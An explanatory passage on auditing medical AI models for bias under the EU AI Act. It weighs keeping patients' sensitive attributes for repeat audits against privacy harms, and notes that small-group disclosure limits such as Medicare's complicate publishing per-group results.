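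As adopted in 2024, Article 10 of the AI Act also lets developers of high-risk systems process specially protected data to detect and correct bias, if strictly necessary. They have to show that other data, including synthetic or anonymous data, would not be enough. They must restrict access to the data, not pass them on, and delete them once the bias is corrected or the storage period ends. The Commission's original proposal for the 2026 amendment moved this permission to a new article and extended it to other AI systems, so developers should check the amended text before relying on it.

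Deleting the data protects patients, but it makes a second audit harder. Alderman and colleagues point out that a model's performance can change over time, and that the groups at risk can change with it. A developer who has deleted the data can't use the same patients to check whether the next version of the model is worse for one of those groups.

The main argument for keeping the attributes is that errors affecting one group are hard to detect without them. Networks can recognise sex and age on an X-ray anyway, so removing the columns mostly hinders the auditor. An auditor could use a network to guess the missing values, but the guesses would be least reliable for patients whose bodies are unusual for their sex or age. Guessing would also override the choice of anyone who had declined to answer.

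Opponents of wider collection can point to serious harms. Alderman and colleagues note that in some countries, a record of someone's sexual orientation could lead to imprisonment or execution. Removing names may not protect people if an outsider can link several datasets about the same person. Fear of disclosure also leads some patients to leave questions blank, and an audit based on those who answered would provide little information about those who didn't.

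The hospital can reduce the conflict by keeping the data, running the model itself and publishing only each group's results, but small groups remain a problem. US Medicare, for example, doesn't allow users of its data to publish counts from 1 to 10, or percentages from which a reader could work them out. If a model found nine of the 12 young women with the disease in the audit example, the hospital couldn't publish either the nine or the three it missed under that rule. It could publish a figure for all women under 60 instead, but a good result for the older ones could hide a poor result for the younger ones.
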